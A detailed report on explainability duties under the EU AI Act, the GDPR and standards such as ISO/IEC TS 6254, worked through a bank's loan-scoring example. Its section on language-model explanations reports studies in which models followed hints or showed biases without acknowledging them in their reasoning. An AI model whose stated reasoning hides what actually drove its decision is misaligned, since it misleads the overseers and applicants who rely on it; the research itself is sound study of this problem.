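The words "where applicable" leave open whether the software company has to build a function that gives reasons. An officer can interpret a score as a prediction without such a function. If the instructions explain that one in eight applicants with a score of 54 later fails to repay, she knows what the number means, although she can't tell why a particular applicant got 54 and not 64. On a stricter reading, nobody can use a score appropriately without some way to notice that it was based on another person's debts. The Act doesn't settle the question, and a standard on transparency would be a natural place to do so.

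Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

If the bank puts its own name on the scorer or substantially modifies it, the bank becomes the provider. The software company would then have to tell the bank about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing, under a 2026 amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A bank that only deploys the scorer has no equivalent right under the Act and still has to negotiate for such access.

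### Telling people that they face AI

Article 50 contains simpler duties of disclosure, which apply whether or not a system is high-risk:

- Providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way.
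- Deployers must inform people whom they expose to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

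If the applicant discussed her loan with the bank's chatbot, the chatbot had to identify itself as AI. Article 50 does not require anyone to tell her about the scoring system, because it never interacts with her. Article 26 will cover that system by requiring deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Neither article entitles her to the reasons for her score.

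### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a way to seek those reasons since 2018. When an organisation makes a decision about someone by solely automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". They can normally also ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained.

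The EU Court of Justice resolved much of this dispute in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose the logic of the assessment, and the agency objected that this was a trade secret. An Austrian federal court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that ruling but declined to, because it thought the agency had already told the customer enough. The customer challenged this decision before Vienna's administrative court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

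The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough, which is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

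A company that invokes trade secrets must hand the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not set a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

The words "actually applied" make the faithfulness of an explanation a legal question. Conformity with IEEE 7001 or ISO/IEC 42001 would not help the bank if a court found that its letter described a procedure the bank had not used.

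The bank's decisions probably count as solely automated, even though a loan officer turns applicants down. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The bank lends only to people who score 60 or above, so the score determines the outcome regardless of the officer's involvement. The bank would have a stronger case if officers reconsidered each application and often overruled the score.

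Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person affected can then obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mainly adds protection when a human had a real part in making the decision.

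A letter that tried to satisfy both laws could tell the applicant that a model scored her at 54, that the bank requires a score of at least 60, and that an officer could have overruled the score but did not. It could add that her recorded debts of €18,000 lowered the score most and that she would have scored 61 with debts of €9,000. If the €18,000 belongs to another customer with the same name, the letter lets her see the error. The GDPR also entitles her to have false data about her corrected. That right and the right to contest an automated decision give her more than the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 do.

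The bank can write this letter only if the software company's product supplies the reasons. Article 86 requires the bank to give the applicant an explanation, but Article 13 requires only enough transparency for deployers to meet their duties under one section of the Act, which doesn't include Article 86. The Act therefore doesn't expressly oblige the software company to equip the bank to give the explanation. Unless a standard adds that obligation, the purchase contract has to include it.

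### How a standard gains legal effect

The Act sets out what high-risk systems must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards. The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has six main steps:

1. The Commission requests a standard. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in 2023 and an amended one in 2025.
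2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard satisfies the law and the request.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

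A standard has legal effect only once it is cited. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*. If the software company followed a cited standard on transparency, a regulator who found the scorer too opaque would have to rebut that presumption. The company could instead demonstrate compliance in its own way, but that is usually harder.

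The Commission can restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if a member state or the European Parliament objects that the standard falls short of the law.

ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard but is not meant for citation. The Commission considered whether it could cover Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, but ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in what their management systems are for.

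ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and an organisation assesses it against its own objectives. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank's head of credit could accept ten uncorrected refusals a year because they fell within a limit the bank had set. A provider applying the Act's definition has to start from the harm to those ten people, whatever the company's objectives are. Assessments under ISO/IEC 42001 also cover consequences for individuals, so the contrast is not absolute.

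### EN 18286 and its failed first vote

JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. The October 2025 draft, parts of which appear in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), explains quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. A provider following the draft would identify its legal duties, plan how to meet them, test and document its system, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. One annex covers consulting people about fundamental rights. The draft's definition of a complaint includes a statement that a system has caused harm, so a letter from the applicant about being refused could count as one.

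The standard is meant for providers, so the software company would use it and the bank could keep its ISO/IEC 42001 system. Another annex matches the clauses of the two standards, which should help a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system avoid building a second one from scratch.

The draft failed its first vote, which national standards bodies cast during the public enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft fell short both in the number of members in favour and in the share of the population they represented. The project editor proposed responses to the enquiry's 1,288 comments, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to discuss requests to reconsider those responses.

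After this review, the standard went to a formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The vote closed on 11 June, and in July Portail Qualité listed EN 18286:2026 as published.

The failed vote shows that national bodies do not approve whatever JTC 21 sends them. But the committee's working papers are confidential, so outsiders can't easily find out which of the 1,288 comments changed the text.

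### The drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight

The standards closest to Articles 12 to 14 belong to the prEN 18229 series, which JTC 21 has reorganised. In February 2026, ETUC described two parts. Part 1 combined logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité listed three parts: logging (Part 1), transparency (Part 2) and human oversight (Part 3). In older articles, "prEN 18229-2" can therefore refer to accuracy and robustness instead of transparency.

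According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the new Part 2 contains terms, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency. It is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. VDE expects it to help them build transparency into every stage of a system's life.

The abstract does not specify whether a provider must supply reasons for individual outputs, the question that matters most to the bank. That may be hard to answer precisely in a text written for every sector. In February 2025, the Commission reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found that the level of detail in their technical requirements was one of the main problems.

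| Document | Subject | Related article of the Act | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers | 17 | Published; CEN's record marked it "Not Harmonized" in June |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft in July |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft in November |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft in July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, in public enquiry until the end of July |
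| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | None | Approved in March; not intended as a harmonised standard |

In its February reply, the Commission said it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal. It can't cite the drafts until CEN and CENELEC finish them. Of the documents in the table, only EN 18286 was both finished and intended for citation, so a provider that wants to rely on it should first check whether the Commission has cited it since June.

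### Why the high-risk duties moved to 2027 and 2028

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July. Duties for the listed uses, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation's recitals give the late standards as a reason, because companies faced a heavier burden than expected without them. They also mention delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

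According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, with a final deadline in any case. The Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates instead. Companies can now plan for a known date, and slow committee work can't by itself delay the law any further. But the duties will apply in December 2027 even if prEN 18229-2 is still a draft.

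As alternatives to standards, the Commission can issue guidance or, under Article 41, write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any but was prepared to reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The postponement also affects the applicant. It covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. The bank could therefore argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

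If the software company lawfully puts the scorer on the market before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. The exemption appears to cover deployers too, so an applicant scored by an old model in 2029 may have no rights under Article 86. Her GDPR rights don't depend on these dates, so *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is more useful to her for now than the AI Act.

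### Private committees and fundamental rights

Critics object that CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, help decide how the Act protects people's rights. A phrase such as "sufficiently transparent" has no purely technical meaning, so the committee writing a standard has to decide, for example, whether a loan officer needs reasons for each score or only an average error rate. That decision affects whether applicants can discover mistakes, and it carries legal weight throughout the EU once the Commission cites the standard.

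Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, took this objection to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It complained that large technology companies dominated JTC 21, and that the public could not see the minutes of its meetings or find out who its experts worked for. It wanted consultants to name their clients, and it wanted rules on openness and balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

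Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also pointed out that the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and requires the Commission to monitor their development in detail. The Court's position was hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how.

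In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result, but not for drafting the text. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21, and about a dozen took part in the 2025 review of the drafts. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, and that until then the case law on public access doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It rejected the rules for expert groups because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

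This last point is a persuasive argument against excluding companies, but not against naming them. A register could show that an expert works for a company that sells credit-scoring software, and the expert could stay on the committee. The argument about legal status is also weaker than it looks, because people who want to influence a standard need to see the discussion before the citation, when the text can still change.

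In January 2025, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* defended the process partly by citing the standards bodies' code of conduct, which includes transparency as a principle. But the Commission's later reply quoted a rule from the code that restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

The evidence on whether industry dominates JTC 21 is inconclusive. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. ETUC reported 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and cautioned that the sample might not be representative. The Commission also conceded that it had no official figures on whom the experts represent. Without a public list of affiliations, neither side can prove its case, which is a good reason to publish one.

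Some groups outside large industry hold influential posts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help pay for this work, and ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standardisation activities. Even so, the Commission acknowledged that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process.

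CEN and CENELEC replied separately, in an annex to the Commission's letter. Their rules keep working documents within the bodies that take part, but every draft goes through a public enquiry open to all interested parties. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The enquiry is a real opportunity to object, as the comments on EN 18286 showed. But it comes after the experts have agreed a full draft, and a small charity may struggle to analyse a long technical text in the time allowed.

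In April 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission for a meeting about the remaining issues. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), noted that the Court had ruled on access to finished standards but not on whether the public interest could also require access to minutes and lists of participants. This leaves more room for disclosure than the Commission's reply suggested.

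The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

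New legislation could go further than these suggestions. The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, but that the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. JTC 21 may well finish the AI standards under the 2012 law.

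## Choosing and checking explanations under ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025 to 2026

Before the bank can tell the refused applicant why it turned her down, someone has to choose a method for producing the reasons and check that they are right. ISO/IEC TS 6254 gives guidance on both tasks. ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition in September 2025, and INCITS (2026), the US committee for information technology standards, has adopted it unchanged. The specification describes explanation methods and relates them to what people want explanations for at each stage of an AI system's life.

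### Objectives before methods

ISO/IEC put people's objectives first because the usefulness of an explanation depends on who receives it and what they will do with it. A developer wants to improve the system or decide whether to release it, so she can use an explanation of its inner workings. AI users want reassurance that a system's decisions are appropriate, and they often have to justify their own actions to others. One of the specification's examples is a doctor who has to tell a patient about a serious illness. A loan officer who turns down an applicant is in a similar position.

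The specification has separate entries for auditors, regulators and the people about whom a system makes decisions. For someone like the refused applicant, ISO/IEC consider it more useful to emphasise things she can understand and control. When several factors may have influenced a decision, the explanation can focus on those within her power, and so "can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings.

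This concession is risky. Suppose the model refused the applicant mainly because of debts of €18,000 that belong to another customer with the same name. The bank could leave the debts out of its letter because they look too large for her to repay soon, and advise her to earn more. She would understand the letter and could act on it, but she would never discover the error. The bank should therefore give the main reasons as well as advice about what she can control.

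### Rationales and justifications

The specification distinguishes between a rationale and a justification for a decision. A rationale identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected that process. An explanation can express either in a way people understand.

Suppose the scorer rejected an applicant because of her short time in her job, but the bank's lending policy also allows it to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income, as hers do. A letter that mentions only her debts would give a justification, even if the model had not used them, and would still count as an explanation under ISO/IEC TS 6254. But it would probably not satisfy the EU Court of Justice, which requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". A contract that requires only "explanations"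 as the specification defines them would allow the software company to supply such justifications, so the bank should ask for rationales.

Two further definitions are useful for testing. Behavioural accuracy is how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Simulatability is people's ability to arrive at the output by applying the given criteria in their heads. The bank could tell ten loan officers that more than three missed payments lead to a refusal, show them 100 past applications, and compare their predictions with the model's decisions.

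A good result would show that the rule predicts the model's decisions, but the model may not use the rule. For example, if people with many missed payments usually have low incomes, a rule about missed payments could predict the refusals of a model that considers only income.

### The life cycle of an explanation component

ISO/IEC treat the part of a system that produces explanations as a component that people design, evaluate, deploy and monitor. For development, evaluation and deployment, the specification covers both the work on this component and what explanations contribute to the rest of the system. At the bank and the software company, the stages might look like this:

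- **Inception:** the bank lists who needs reasons and why. It does this before the software company picks a type of model, because a scorecard and a neural network need different methods.
- **Design and development:** the software company builds a function that returns reasons. Its engineers use the function too, and might discover that the model relies on which branch received the application.
- **Verification and validation:** testers check whether the reasons are faithful and whether applicants understand them. They also use the reasons to look for faults in the scorer.
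- **Deployment:** the company releases the model and the explanation function as a pair. An update to the model alone could leave the scores correct and the reasons wrong.
- **Operation, monitoring and continuous validation:** the bank counts the appeals that reveal a false reason and repeats its tests on recent applications.
- **Re-evaluation:** the bank reconsiders what people need, for example after a court ruling gives applicants new rights.
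- **Retirement:** the bank keeps the old model and its explanation function for as long as applicants can contest old decisions.

A model's retirement is easy to overlook. If the bank deletes the old model as soon as it installs a new one, it can still look up an applicant's score but can no longer test why she received it.

### Describing what the applicant and the validator need

The specification also provides terms for describing the explanation someone needs. The table presents the main terms as questions, with answers for the applicant and for the bank's model validator, an employee who independently checks a model before the bank uses it.

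| Property | Question for the bank | Applicant | Model validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience expertise | What does the reader already know? | Her own finances, but nothing about the model | Statistics and the bank's lending data |
| Scope | Does the explanation cover one decision or the whole model? | Her refusal | All decisions, and those about particular groups |
| Completeness | What can it leave out? | Facts that made little difference | As little as possible, since a feature that should have no effect may have one |
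| Depth | How far into the system should it go? | Her recorded data and the cut-off of 60 | The features, their interactions and the training data |
| Reasoning path | Where does it start? | At the refusal, working back to what would change it | At the data, working forward to the score |
| Form | How should it look? | A short letter | Tables, charts and a tool for trying out cases |

ISO/IEC TS 6254 lists six forms of explanation: numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive. The bank could offer the applicant more than one, such as a letter with a link to a tool that recalculates her score.

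### Four families of methods

Once the bank has described a need, it can look for a method in the specification's four technical families:

- **Empirical analysis** studies a system's behaviour over many cases. A tester might calculate the scorer's error rate for each type of employment. She might also remove a feature and measure how much worse the model performs, which is called ablation.
- **Post hoc interpretation** analyses a finished model. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations belong here.
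- **Inherently interpretable components** are parts that people can read directly, such as a scorecard. The rest of the system can still be opaque. For example, a neural network could read the figures on a scanned payslip and pass them to the scorecard.
- **Architecture- and task-driven methods** build explanation into the way the system does its task. The software company could make the scorer estimate first whether an applicant can afford the loan and then how reliably she pays, and show both results. The officer would see which of them was low, although each estimate could still come from an opaque model.

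A counterfactual suits the applicant well because it starts from the decision to refuse her, and she can understand it without knowing how the model works. The letter should also state the recorded values that lowered her score most, so she can spot errors in them.

The validator should start with empirical analysis, as far as the software company gives her the access she needs. Suppose she finds that the scorer is wrong for 8% of applicants overall but 19% of self-employed applicants. She can then block the model's release or restrict it to employees. A self-employed applicant could learn from these figures that the scorer is unreliable for people like her, but not why her own application was refused.

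One applicant's counterfactual is just as unhelpful to the validator, but ten thousand counterfactuals might help her, for instance if many showed that a different job title would have reversed the decision. The bank can therefore use the same method for both readers if it changes the scope.

### Guidance without a pass mark

ISO/IEC TS 6254 is limited to describing methods and giving guidance on them, and its list of approaches is explicitly non-exhaustive. It sets no minimum for how faithful or understandable an explanation must be. One bank could accept reasons that pass a counterfactual check in 70% of test cases while another requires 95%, and both could be following the guidance. The specification is therefore most useful together with a contract or internal rule that sets the minimum.

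Annex C covers concerns and limitations, which the March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) divided into cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and communication problems such as information overload. Two of these could easily affect the bank's loan officer. If she already distrusts self-employed people, she may stop checking once she sees "irregular income" among the reasons (confirmation bias). A convincing explanation could also persuade her not to overrule a wrong score.

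### Explanations that a language model writes

Excessive persuasion is a particular danger with large language models, because they write fluent explanations whether or not their decisions are sound. Suppose the software company replaces its scorer with a language model that reads the whole application, writes step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) and then recommends a decision. The bank would have plenty of text about every refusal and might be tempted to include it in the letters.

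Two of the methods in ISO/IEC TS 6254 fit such a system: rationale-based processing, in which the decision builds on a rationale, and generating a rationale as an auxiliary output alongside the decision. But the model's text is a rationale in the defined sense only if it identifies something that affected the decision; otherwise it is at best a justification.

Researchers can't settle this by reading the text, so they run experiments. They often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed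 the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this in under 2% of cases.

Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions at levels from undergraduate to graduate and professional, and made every hint point to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and he calculated

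$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}} = \frac{7{,}161}{10{,}276} \approx 69.7\%$$

The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer in the two cases he could compare, so models released since then may have higher rates.

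These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. Young mainly used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. His second method searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
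| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young advises caution about the absolute rates but considers the ranking of models stable. The ranking seems less stable than that, because Qwen3.5-27B came seventh using Claude Sonnet 4 and first using the second method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

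Chance is another source of error, because Young ran each question once with each hint. A model could switch to the hinted option by chance, and its reasoning would then count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. Still, chance can't easily explain why models acknowledged some kinds of hint twice as often as others.

For the bank, the most useful result may be that the hint was mentioned far more often in the reasoning than in the final answers. A rougher keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, although short answers naturally leave things out. Either way, an applicant who saw only the final answer would miss most of the evidence, so the bank should keep the full reasoning for its own reviewers.

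### What moved loan decisions without appearing in the reasoning

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model read a small sample of the applications and suggested factors that might affect the decisions, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. The researchers then used software to write two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and compared the decisions.

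They flagged a factor if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The main findings for loans were:

- Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points.
- Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points.
- Two favoured formal writing, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.
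- Claude Sonnet 4 favoured members of minority religions by 3.7 points, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

The applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A letter based on the refusal would have quoted a correct figure and given a plausible reason, and the applicant could not have detected the influence of religion from it. Slack and colleagues had to design a model specifically to hide its bias from LIME and SHAP, but nobody designed the omission here.

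The effects are small, although a difference of 3.7 percentage points means 370 more approvals per 10,000 applications. The applications were synthetic, and some altered versions may have differed in more than the intended factor. The software that checked whether the reasoning cited a factor agreed with human judges 84% of the time. Most of its errors were finding citations that the humans did not, which would cause the method to miss biases rather than report false ones. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted secret biases in a model, their method found 85% of them. It can only test factors that someone or something has suggested, so it can't prove that a model has no other biases.

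Training a model to reason at length didn't obviously reduce unmentioned biases. In loan decisions, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many as a related model without such training.

### What the inside of a model can reveal

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal calculations to try to avoid relying on the text it writes. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic researchers traced how parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another as it produced an answer, and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. From the graph, they could see that in some cases the model had been given an answer and had made up plausible reasoning to support it, which they could not tell from the text.

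Other methods intervene in the model. One removes the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and measures whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the step probably wasn't needed. Arcuschin and colleagues also cite research on hiring decisions which found that a model's internal representations of demographic traits cause biases like those in their own results.

Researchers can therefore explain some individual outputs by examining the model's internals, but this doesn't yet give the bank a dependable source of reasons. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether interpretability tools improved predictions of how Qwen3-8B, a small model, would behave in counterfactual experiments. The tools didn't improve on predictions made from the transcript alone. When the transcript included the model's reasoning, those predictions scored 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing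 and 1 is perfect. Other tools or larger models might give a different result.

An attribution graph also suits a developer better than an applicant. Producing one requires access to the model's internals, so the software company would have to do it. Because the graph takes training to read, someone would then have to explain it to the applicant, and that explanation could introduce new errors.

### Useful to reviewers but unsafe in a letter

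The score of 0.87 is also a reason to take the text seriously, since reasoning can help predict a model's behaviour without fully accounting for it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

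Reasoning may also be more reliable when the model needs it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes experiments that inserted errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they affected what followed. How much the text mattered depended on the difficulty of the task. This is less reassuring for loans than for hard mathematics, because a model that compares a few figures may settle on a decision early and write the rest afterwards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

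A reviewer at the bank has good reason to investigate when a model's reasoning cites an applicant's religion. The citation isn't proof, because a model may mention a trait only to call it irrelevant, as Grok 4.1 Fast did in the loan experiment. The reviewer can learn much less from reasoning that doesn't mention religion, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4 show.

The applicant can't investigate because she sees only one letter, cannot run the model again, and has no other cases for comparison. The human participants who predicted better with explanations also became more confident, which is harmless when an explanation is right but could stop someone from appealing when it is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's account of itself is unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that flattery, invention or bias can make it coherent but misleading. Two identical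 applicants could also receive different reasons, since the paper points out that a model can change both its answer and its explanation when someone repeats a question.

Better training may narrow the gap. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, proposes changing the factors that a model cited as decisive in its reasoning, checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly, and training it on the result. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that improvements on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others. A supplier that claims its model is now "faithful" should therefore name the test it used.

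The bank can apply a similar check to each letter without retraining anything. If the model's text gives debts of €18,000 as the reason for refusal, the bank halves that figure and resubmits the application, perhaps 20 times because the answers vary. If the model approves 17 of the 20 changed applications but only two of 20 unchanged ones, the debts mattered and can go in the letter. If approvals hardly change, the bank should leave the debts out. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test on changes that models themselves propose, and also measures how small those changes are. Size matters because, according to research that Arcuschin and colleagues cite, models tend to propose either far more change than necessary or too little to alter the decision.

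This check would confirm that the debts mattered, but it wouldn't rule out that the applicant's religion or writing style also mattered. To rule that out, the bank needs paired tests across thousands of applications, which are the validator's job, not the letter writer's.

The bank could also avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract income, debts and missed payments from the applicant's documents, and using a scorecard to calculate the score. The reasons in the letter would then come from the scorecard's points, and the applicant could check the extracted figures against her documents.

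## Deciding what to disclose and to whom under ISO/IEC 12792, 2025 to 2026

People may need to know more about the loan scorer than why it refused an application. The loan officer needs to know how often it is wrong, and the bank's engineers need to know what data it learned from. The software company would rather keep some of this private. ISO/IEC 12792 gives them all a common list of what could be disclosed. Researchers had already proposed datasheets and model cards for this purpose, and developers still use both.

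### Datasheets and model cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet records why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses it suits, and who maintains it. The datasheet for the loan scorer's training data might record that it covers 200,000 past loans. It should also record that the data includes only people who received a loan, because the software company can't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

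In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that record a trained model's type and version, intended uses, training data, test results and any ethical considerations. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, so a card could show the scorer's higher error rate for self-employed applicants.

Auditors can use such documents as evidence. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which links the Act's requirements to verification methods, includes a check that datasheets on a dataset's origin and composition are accessible.

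Neither document has an obvious place for the bank's own decisions, such as the cut-off of 60, the officer's power to overrule the score and the appeal procedure. These concern how the bank uses the system, and the software company may not know about them when it writes the model card.

### Four levels of information

ISO/IEC 12792 covers this wider ground. ISO/IEC developed it together with Europe's JTC 21, and it is now a European standard too. It sorts information about an AI system into four levels:

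| Level | Some of the elements | Possible content for the loan scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental disclosures | How the scorer has changed loan officers' work, and the electricity it uses |
| System | Intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, logging, human factors | It scores personal loans only, and an officer may overrule it |
| Model | Type of technology, features, procedure for building the model, functional correctness | A neural network with four features, and its error rates |
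| Dataset | Provenance, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | Past loans from three banks, with few self-employed borrowers |

The system level has the most headings. One of them, "comparison with alternative systems", would be a good place to report how accurate a readable scorecard is on the same data, as Rudin proposed. The software company could use another, on access to internal elements, to state whether the bank's validator may inspect the model or only submit applications to it.

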